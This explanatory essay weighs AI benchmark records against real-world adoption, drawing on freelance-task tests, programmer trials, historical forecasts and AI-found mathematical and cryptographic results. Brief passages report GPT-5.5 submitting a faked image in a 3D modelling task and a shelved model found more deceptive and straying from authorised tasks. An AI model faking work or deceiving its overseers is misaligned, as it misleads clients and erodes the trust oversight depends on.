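The best AI systems of 2026 could do 76%, 46% or 16% of a set of professional tasks, depending on the test. The highest figure is from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The 46% figure is from Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a page of results for 122 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, although its score, which appears to give partial credit, was 77.4%. Mercor and Snorkel AI both sell services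 to AI developers.

Partial credit also matters in *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular jobs from their own research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average, but an employee who did two-thirds of each job would leave a colleague to find and finish the rest.

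The 16% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built with the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had sold through the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported the July results.

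| System | Reported | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | Between the two rounds | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in about nine months, but part of the rise came from the test setup. In July, a second agent acted as a demanding client that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to produce the same amount of text. It attempted only 218 of the projects before US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all the rest, it would still have scored 14.6%.

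The index measures ability to do whole jobs, but no client paid for the AI's work. The projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, computing would have cost about $930 per accepted project, more than freelancers charged on average. The actual computing cost was probably lower, but it doesn't include the time a client would spend rejecting the other five projects in six.

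The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI. The automated reviewers ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model. These errors are some reason for caution about OpenAI's figures too, because an AI classifier judged the success rates in an earlier edition of its report. But checking code may be easier than checking a 3D model, and the classifier left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

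Clients' spending is evidence of AI adoption. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Freelancers can therefore lose some kinds of work to AI while gaining others, and a chart of accepted projects would not show this.

### Programmers with and without AI

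The best-known attempt to measure output is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

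The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The models are long out of date, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

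METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten people from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers both results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks to avoid being assigned to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

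AI adoption had spread far enough to make the experiment an unreliable measure of output, because the missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most. In an invented example, if programmers held back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time for those, a measured saving of 4% would correspond to a true saving of about 13%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the tasks that remained. The saving was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmer had predicted a large gain.

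A newer pilot avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later. The Fable users took 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus users had after eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a large difference for two models released so close together, but it comes from one task with a single number to improve, and the pilot had no group without AI.

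### The time it takes to check

Unreliable agents cost their users time, and a simple formula gives the point at which they become worth using. Let T be the time a person needs for a task, p the chance that the agent succeeds, and r the time it takes to brief the agent and check its work. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected time is

r + (1 − p)T

which is less than T only if p is greater than r/T.

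If a three-hour task needs half an hour of briefing and checking, delegating it saves 6% of the time at OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, and 29% at October's 46%. The saving grew almost fivefold while the success rate only doubled, which may help explain why researchers' use rose so steeply. If briefing and checking take an hour and a half, however, the agent must succeed at least half the time for delegation to break even, so at 46% the user would still be better off without it. Two professions could therefore adopt the same model a year or more apart because one can check the model's work faster.

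Programmers can often check an agent's work with automatic tests, while an architect or a lawyer may have to review all of it. The formula also assumes that the user notices every failure and leaves the agent alone until it finishes. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at the company in the previous six months needed at least one intervention.

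*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes an older medical example among its 28 cases in which good test results didn't lead to useful products. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's own tests. In hospitals it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients, so staff had many extra warnings to check and still couldn't assume that a patient without an alert was free of sepsis. The program was a conventional predictive model, not a chatbot, but it put the same burden of checking on its users.

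### The same tool in different workplaces

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, was nearly universal inside the company but lower and more uneven elsewhere. Since both groups have much the same tool, the difference must come mostly from what users know about it, what they pay, and how easily their work can be arranged around it. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, but the finding that outsiders lag does little to promote the product.

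The lag may not last long. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people outside software development. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures measure how many people use Codex and what they ask it to do, but not whether it completes the work.

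Part of the change is dropping old habits. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as people took their questions to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A company that still requires its experts to attend such sessions gets less from the same agent.

Many jobs also include work that an agent can't do at all. After trying Claude Fable 5.2, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick judged it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he also points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). If computer tasks take up 40% of someone's week, an agent that did them perfectly and instantly would still leave the other 60%.

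Adoption also differs greatly between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A weekly user may ask only one question a week, so these counts cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays.

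### Rules and responsibility

Regulators can stop a product that works most of the time, as California did when it suspended the permits of Cruise's driverless taxis. Most office work needs no such permit, but the law tends to hold a person responsible for it, and that person has to decide how much to check. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. A more reliable model makes such mistakes rarer, but the lawyer who signs a filing is still responsible for what it says.

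In the formula above, a rule that requires a qualified person to review every result sets a minimum for r, however high p becomes. On a three-hour task with an hour of required review, even a perfect agent can save at most two-thirds of the time.

Rules can also make a model unavailable after people have started using it. Export controls cut short Fable 5's freelance test, leaving 22 projects unfinished. A business that had rebuilt its work around the model would have had more to lose, and that risk gives cautious managers a reason to wait.

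### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Developers sometimes hold back models that work. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited weeks rather than years for a successor.

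The gap may be larger than that. On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. The report relies on insiders' accounts and gives no scores, so it doesn't establish how many months ahead the models are.

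Better reliability or cheaper checking would shorten the other lags, but withholding is different because a more capable model may be harder to release. OpenAI's September report describes a case inside the company. On 7 August, early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine the model to more secure research environments, so even its own staff could not use their best model freely. The following week, the computing power going to models of that class in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

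Companies may also delay deployment deliberately. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If companies slowed down by releasing less while continuing to train, the gap between the best model and the best product would widen.

### Does wide adoption set the pace?

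*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed, and they expect the later ones to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the building, the machines and the jobs around it, which took about forty years. Fast progress in the laboratory is consistent with this view. In a follow-up that September, they stressed that "normal" did not mean small or predictable.

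Bengio and colleagues state that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that AI has spread unusually fast, because such comparisons leave out how much people use it. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The objection was a good one in 2024, but it is weaker in 2026 for programmers, some of whom refuse to work without AI, and Codex users are giving it longer tasks. Whether the objection still holds for the average worker depends on hours of use, which a count of weekly users does not measure.

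The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, puts most weight on what happens inside AI laboratories. If AI speeds up AI research, a few thousand researchers can produce much better models before most offices have changed anything. The group's latest update, from November 2026, gave its authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

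Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

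Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The 1.9 is also a change in the slope of a benchmark index, and a company can steepen that slope by training on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks.

A second figure from Anthropic makes the estimate harder to interpret. The company reckons that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. If a share f of the work takes no time at all and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole goes

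1/(1 − f)

times as fast. With f at 0.26 this is 1.35, well short of 1.9. AI may also have sped up the work that people still led, or let them run experiments they would otherwise have skipped. Or more of the acceleration came from computing power and other causes than METR guessed. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26%, which adds to the uncertainty.

The formula also lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument inside a laboratory. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of it, including the parts hardest to automate. OpenAI expects those parts and computing power to become the bottlenecks. But laboratories have fewer of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, because their staff already use agents all day and no regulator has to approve each experiment.

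The two sides are partly forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project could be right about the best model of 2027 while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most workplaces that year. They disagree about what happens next. A sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of fitting into a workplace itself, by learning a company's procedures, writing the missing software and checking its own results, which would shorten the kind of long redesign that factories needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits lie mostly in organisations, laws and the need to learn from real use, which a more capable model doesn't remove. The evidence from 2026 points to fast adoption where users can check work easily, but we can't infer much from it about hospitals or courts.

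### Cheap copies

AI models can be adopted faster than aircraft because a developer can offer a new model to every customer on the day of release, although serving them all still takes many computers. Each Concorde took many months to build, and airlines flew only 14.

AI prices also fall much faster than prices did in aviation. In March 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The cost of matching the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of at least 250 in about a year. One reason is better algorithms, which Ho and colleagues estimated were raising efficiency about sixfold a year. By comparison, the cost of a seat-mile on the best new airliner fell by a factor of about 2.4 in the eleven years between the first 707s and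 the 747.

Cheaper models now sometimes match more expensive ones from the same company. On Mercor's test of banking, law and consulting, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% and its higher-tier Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%. The margins of error are nearly five points, so the two are effectively tied.

Competitors also copy advances quickly. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that such models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. Chinese models have matched some leading American ones on particular tests. In Snorkel AI's results, for example, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of the tasks, and Kimi produced less than half as much text. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has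 published the weights of earlier Kimi models.

These lags are far shorter than the 13 years that airliners took to reach the speed of jet fighters. But they are lags between one benchmark score and another, and the price includes only what the user pays for computing. If an agent's work on a job costs $20 and a person then spends $50 worth of time checking it, a tenfold fall in the agent's price cuts the total from $70 to $52, or by about a quarter. Similarly, once panels became a small part of the cost of a home solar installation, further falls in panel prices reduced the homeowner's total cost by much less.

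Users also do not necessarily spend less when the price of old performance falls. OpenAI's researchers quadrupled their use in about two months because they wanted more agents and better models. Airlines stopped paying for extra speed once it cost more than their passengers' time was worth. AI users, at least those in the laboratories, have not yet reached that point, but a company that had to pay $600,000 a year for each employee's agents might reach it sooner.

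The open-weight lag also depends on what developers release. Epoch AI measured it against the best publicly known models. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models for internal use, open-weight developers could catch up with every product on sale and still be well behind those internal models.

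## When a single demonstration is what matters

The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 showed that a Soviet rocket could reach orbital velocity, which meant that a similar rocket could probably carry a bomb to the United States. The satellite weighed 184 pounds, carried no people or cargo, and stopped transmitting after about three weeks. Within ten months Congress had voted to create NASA, and the rocket's failure rate made little difference to the reaction.

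Record curves should work best for predicting single demonstrations, and their most famous success is Sputnik. According to Stine, the Air Force officers who drew the 1953 speed curve used it to predict that something would reach orbital velocity late in 1957.

### Did the curve predict Sputnik?

Stine told the story in 1961, more than three years after the launch, and it is hard to confirm from earlier sources. Science News' *Speed Forecasting Time* (28 March 1953) was probably about producing weather forecasts faster rather than forecasting speed. Davis, whose office drew the curve, wrote in December 1956 that it might take fifty years to put a man in space with the missile designs of the day, though new ideas could bring it sooner. Gagarin went up on an adapted missile four years and four months later. Davis was writing about crewed flight, so he didn't contradict a forecast about speed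 alone, but he doesn't seem to have trusted his office's curve.

By then, predicting 1957 would not have been daring. In July 1955 the United States had announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and the Soviet Union announced similar plans within days. In a session printed in Naval Research Reviews (1957), John Hagen, who ran the American project, admitted that it was behind its working plans but still on time for the Geophysical Year. The prediction is therefore impressive only if the officers made it in 1953.

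Extending the speed data available in 1953 doesn't easily give 1957 as the date for reaching 17,500 mph. The table extends several curves to that speed, using speeds the officers could have known by the end of 1953.

| Points used | Curve | Year of orbital velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Wright aeroplane (30 mph, 1903), Bell X-1A (1,600 mph, 1953) | Exponential | About 1984 |
| Bell X-1 (700 mph, 1947), Bell X-1A | Exponential | About 1972 |
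| All three aircraft | Formula that reaches infinite speed | About 1965 |
| V-2 missile (3,500 mph, 1944), two-stage Bumper rocket (5,150 mph, 1949) | Exponential | About 1964 |

All four dates are too late, by between 7 and 27 years. An officer drawing the line by eye could have made it steeper, and one who knew about the missile programmes would have had good reason to. But any improvement in the forecast would then have come from what the officer knew about missiles, and the curve would mostly have illustrated that knowledge.

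Suppose they did write down 1957 in 1953. A year picked at random from the next twenty would have had a 5% chance of being right. If a good method gets the year right half the time, a correct forecast multiplies the odds that the curve was a good method by ten. That would be strong evidence if nobody had selected the example, but people retell the forecasts that came true. If twenty people had each guessed at random, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was right, and we would hear about that one. Stine's other curves did badly. One implied that Earth would not have room for everybody by the early 21st century. The speed curve also failed later, since it projected near-infinite speed in 1982.

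### Experts who were too cautious

The curve's defenders can fairly reply that the experts' forecasts were worse. An editor's note printed with Stine's essay lists several made after Sputnik was in orbit.

| Forecast | First person in space or orbit | First people on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | About 2000 |
| Stine, around the same time | 1967 | Not given |
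| *Look* magazine's pooled experts, early 1958 | 1970–1980 | 1990s |
| *Look* again, January 1960 | By the end of 1961 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | April 1961 | July 1969 |

The first three forecasts of human spaceflight were between 6 and 19 years late. Two years later *Look* got both dates right. In between, the United States had set up NASA and chosen its first astronauts, so the experts could base their dates on actual programmes. (They still expected the Echo satellite in 1963, and NASA launched it eight months after the article appeared.)

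In *Conservatives*, a passage from a National Academy of Sciences study group report, F. H. Clauser (1967) described such caution as a habit. Engineers see the problems in front of them and "conjure up visions of a natural barrier ahead", Clauser wrote, so they draw a curve that flattens like the growth of an animal population. The examples included aircraft speed, engine power and radar range. Engines and radars kept improving for decades, but nobody has flown a powered aeroplane faster than William Knight did in October 1967, when he reached 4,520 mph in the X-15.

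The Air Force came to a similar view of Project Forecast, a study it ran in 1963 and 1964. According to Gorn's *Harnessing the Genie* (1988), the study was meant to revitalise the service's thinking by connecting national policy with new science and weapons. The technologies it favoured led to the C-5 transport, laser-guided bombs and the Space Shuttle. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Shortcuts to the Future* (1987) quotes Major David Glasgow, who said the Air Force had re-examined the study and found it "extremely conservative" almost throughout.

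Glasgow ran the programme office of the successor study, Forecast II, which had a claim on at least a tenth of a $1.5 billion research budget. The office had an interest in finding the previous forecast too timid. Glasgow expected progress to exceed the new study's forecasts as well. According to the article, the X-30 aerospace plane and hypersonic strategic missiles might be ready before 2000. The government cancelled the X-30 in the 1990s before anyone had built one, and no American hypersonic missile was in service by 2000. A forecaster who had made the second study's forecasts bolder because the first study was too cautious would have made them less accurate.

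Neither study was simply too cautious or too bold. The first recommended no heavy investment in computers because the Air Force expected the electronics industry to meet military needs. But the industry then designed its microprocessors mainly for commercial customers.

### When one success is enough

A single success can be enough if people can reuse the result at little cost, or if using it once has very large effects. The arithmetic for reuse is short. Let each attempt cost F and succeed with probability p, and let each later use of a successful result cost c. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so n uses cost

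F/p + nc

in total, or c + F/(pn) each. If an attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds 1% of the time, the first success costs $100,000. Spread over 10,000 uses at $1 each, that comes to $11 per use. Raising the success rate to 50% would cut the figure to $1.20, which is welcome but hardly decides whether anyone uses the result.

If every use needs a new success, each use costs F/p, or $100,000, no matter how many uses there are. Fast aircraft also need a new success for each use, although they fail less often. Each Blackbird flight needed its own fuel, tankers, crew and maintenance, and the July 1976 record did not make the next flight cheaper.

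Someone also has to recognise the success. If checking each attempt costs v, the first success costs (F + v)/p on average. If checking is unreliable, 100 attempts that include one good answer may be worth nothing.

### A proof about points in a plane

Mathematical proofs meet the condition almost perfectly. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid so that a more common distance becomes the unit, Erdős got about

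n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points can be written as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Adding a number of size 1 to any point gives another point one unit away, so a set has many unit distances if many of these sums are also in the set. The model replaced these numbers with ones from larger number systems in algebraic number theory. As the systems grow, they contain more numbers of size 1, enough that the average number of points one unit away from a given point grows as a fixed power of n.

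Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked and simplified the argument. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people then improved the explanation with the help of Codex. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it verified the proof before studying how often its models could solve this one. The conjecture would be just as false if the model had failed 999 times in 1,000, though the success rate is interesting for other reasons.

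Other mathematicians could build on the proof without paying for the computing again. The original gave no value for δ, and the short version by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, raised it to 0.014. Leaving constants aside, for 10^100 points the larger value multiplies the number of pairs by about 25, while the smaller one has almost no effect. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) lists more follow-up work, including an online discussion that began the day after the announcement and a dataset from 6 June. Senger published an unfinished attempt from 2015–2021, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), because so many people had become interested in the problem again.

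Another group then reached the same central construction with a different company's model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the system of the same name, which runs many AI agents together, wrote a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The group already knew that the conjecture was false, so an attempt at the problem was much more likely to succeed than it had been in April.

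Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't say this is what happened. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by roughly 2^k + t, where k is the number of bits of hints an expert would need and t is the time to finish once they have the hints. Ten bits give 1,024 possible hints to try, and 40 give about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint, and one that few people working on this problem had taken seriously.

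Gowers guesses that this proof needed fairly short hints. If so, it is the sort of problem where attempts that take little compute and a reliable check help a lot. He doesn't expect AI to stay limited to such problems. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, adds that the result brought no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Mathematicians can reuse the theorem freely, but it may not help them much with the next problem.

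### A weakness in cryptography

Once someone finds an attack on a cipher, others can copy it as easily as a proof and can use it to do harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a version of the common cipher AES with fewer steps than the full cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

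The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, points out that the discoverers can send the code to anyone who doubts the attack. Attacks that only speed up a calculation, like the one on AES, are harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

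In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so the remedy is to replace the algorithms wherever people use them. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told journalists that a discovery about algorithms in current use was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

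The companies are withholding their methods, which makes sense only because others could reuse them. But they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Each use may still need too much computing power, or the weaknesses may reduce a safety margin without breaking anything yet. In the formula above, c could be very large, but neither company has given a figure for it. Whitehouse confirmed only that the discovery was real.

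### A first weapon test

Nuclear weapons meet the condition differently, because each one is expensive but a few are enough. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped one of the same design on Nagasaki 24 days later. It had never tested the uranium design it used on Hiroshima. The New Mexico test made the Nagasaki bomb more certain to work but not much cheaper, because each bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, which took enormous factories to produce.

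The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, had large effects even though the bomb was not used in war. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for it. The Soviet Union had hardly any bombs in 1949, and American planners knew little about how reliable they were, but even a bomb with only an even chance of destroying a city would be a serious threat. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

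### Warnings and safety thresholds

The best result is the right thing to measure for AI safety thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or government must take precautions. Suppose a model gives someone a 0.1% chance of success at something dangerous on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for 100 tries and over 99.99% for 10,000, even though an employer would consider a model that unreliable useless. This only works if people can make many tries and recognise a success. Someone using a code-breaking program can do both. With a biological weapon, materials, laboratory skill and the risk of getting caught limit the number of tries.

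A record is roughly the most to expect from deployed systems, but somebody might still beat it. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, and an attacker may find a better setup than the testers did. Failed tests provide only weak reassurance. If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate another 100 tries would produce at least one success 95% of the time. A developer that tests for danger with a small budget and a standard setup is likely to set a threshold that triggers too late.

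How early a warning has to come depends on how long the defence takes. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as an inequality: there is a problem if

x + y > z

where x is how long data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the algorithm, and z is the time until someone can break it. If medical records must stay secret for ten years and the replacement takes one, an attack ten years away is already too close, because a thief can copy the encrypted records today and read them later.

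Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to newer standards, but now plan to finish by the end of June 2027, less than seven months after their statement. Open-weight models are some months behind the best public ones, so slower organisations might not finish before other people can find the same weaknesses. The companies test for such abilities before release partly to give defenders time. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in that argument, but they did find weaknesses separately, which supports it.

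Even when a single demonstration matters, the right response also depends on the cost of acting and the harm it might prevent. A precaution that costs C is worth taking if p × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that it prevents a harm of size H. Most organisations would have had to replace their cryptography anyway, so doing it sooner adds a modest cost and is worthwhile even if p is small. Keeping a useful model from millions of customers costs far more, so it requires stronger evidence.

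### The same bound in a forecast of jobs and growth

In 1958, after Sputnik, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961 they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. The rocket that launched Sputnik took many hours to prepare and needed a huge, exposed launch site, so the Soviet Union deployed only a few. The high figure was useful for deciding how to protect American bombers, but as a forecast of the Soviet arsenal it was about 20 to 50 times too high. It also fed the "missile gap" that John F. Kennedy campaigned on in 1960.

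People have made the same mistake about jobs. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Programs did match specialists on some kinds of scan in tests. But radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, patients would have waited longer for their results.

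For economic growth, a rough estimate of the share of labour costs saved is

s × a × c

where s is the share of labour costs in tasks that AI has done successfully at least once, a is the share of that work for which people actually use it, and c is the saving after paying for the AI and for checking. In an invented case with s at 40%, a at 25% and c at 30%, the saving is 3%. A forecaster who has only the record knows s, and by treating the other two as 100% would predict 40%, about 13 times too much. A finance minister who borrowed against that growth would be in trouble well before the technology was.

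Reusable results are an exception because they can be adopted very quickly. In 2025 Google reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning work to the company's computers, and that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google had to find the rule only once to apply it across its data centres, but the gain stayed at 0.7% because the rule only assigned work.
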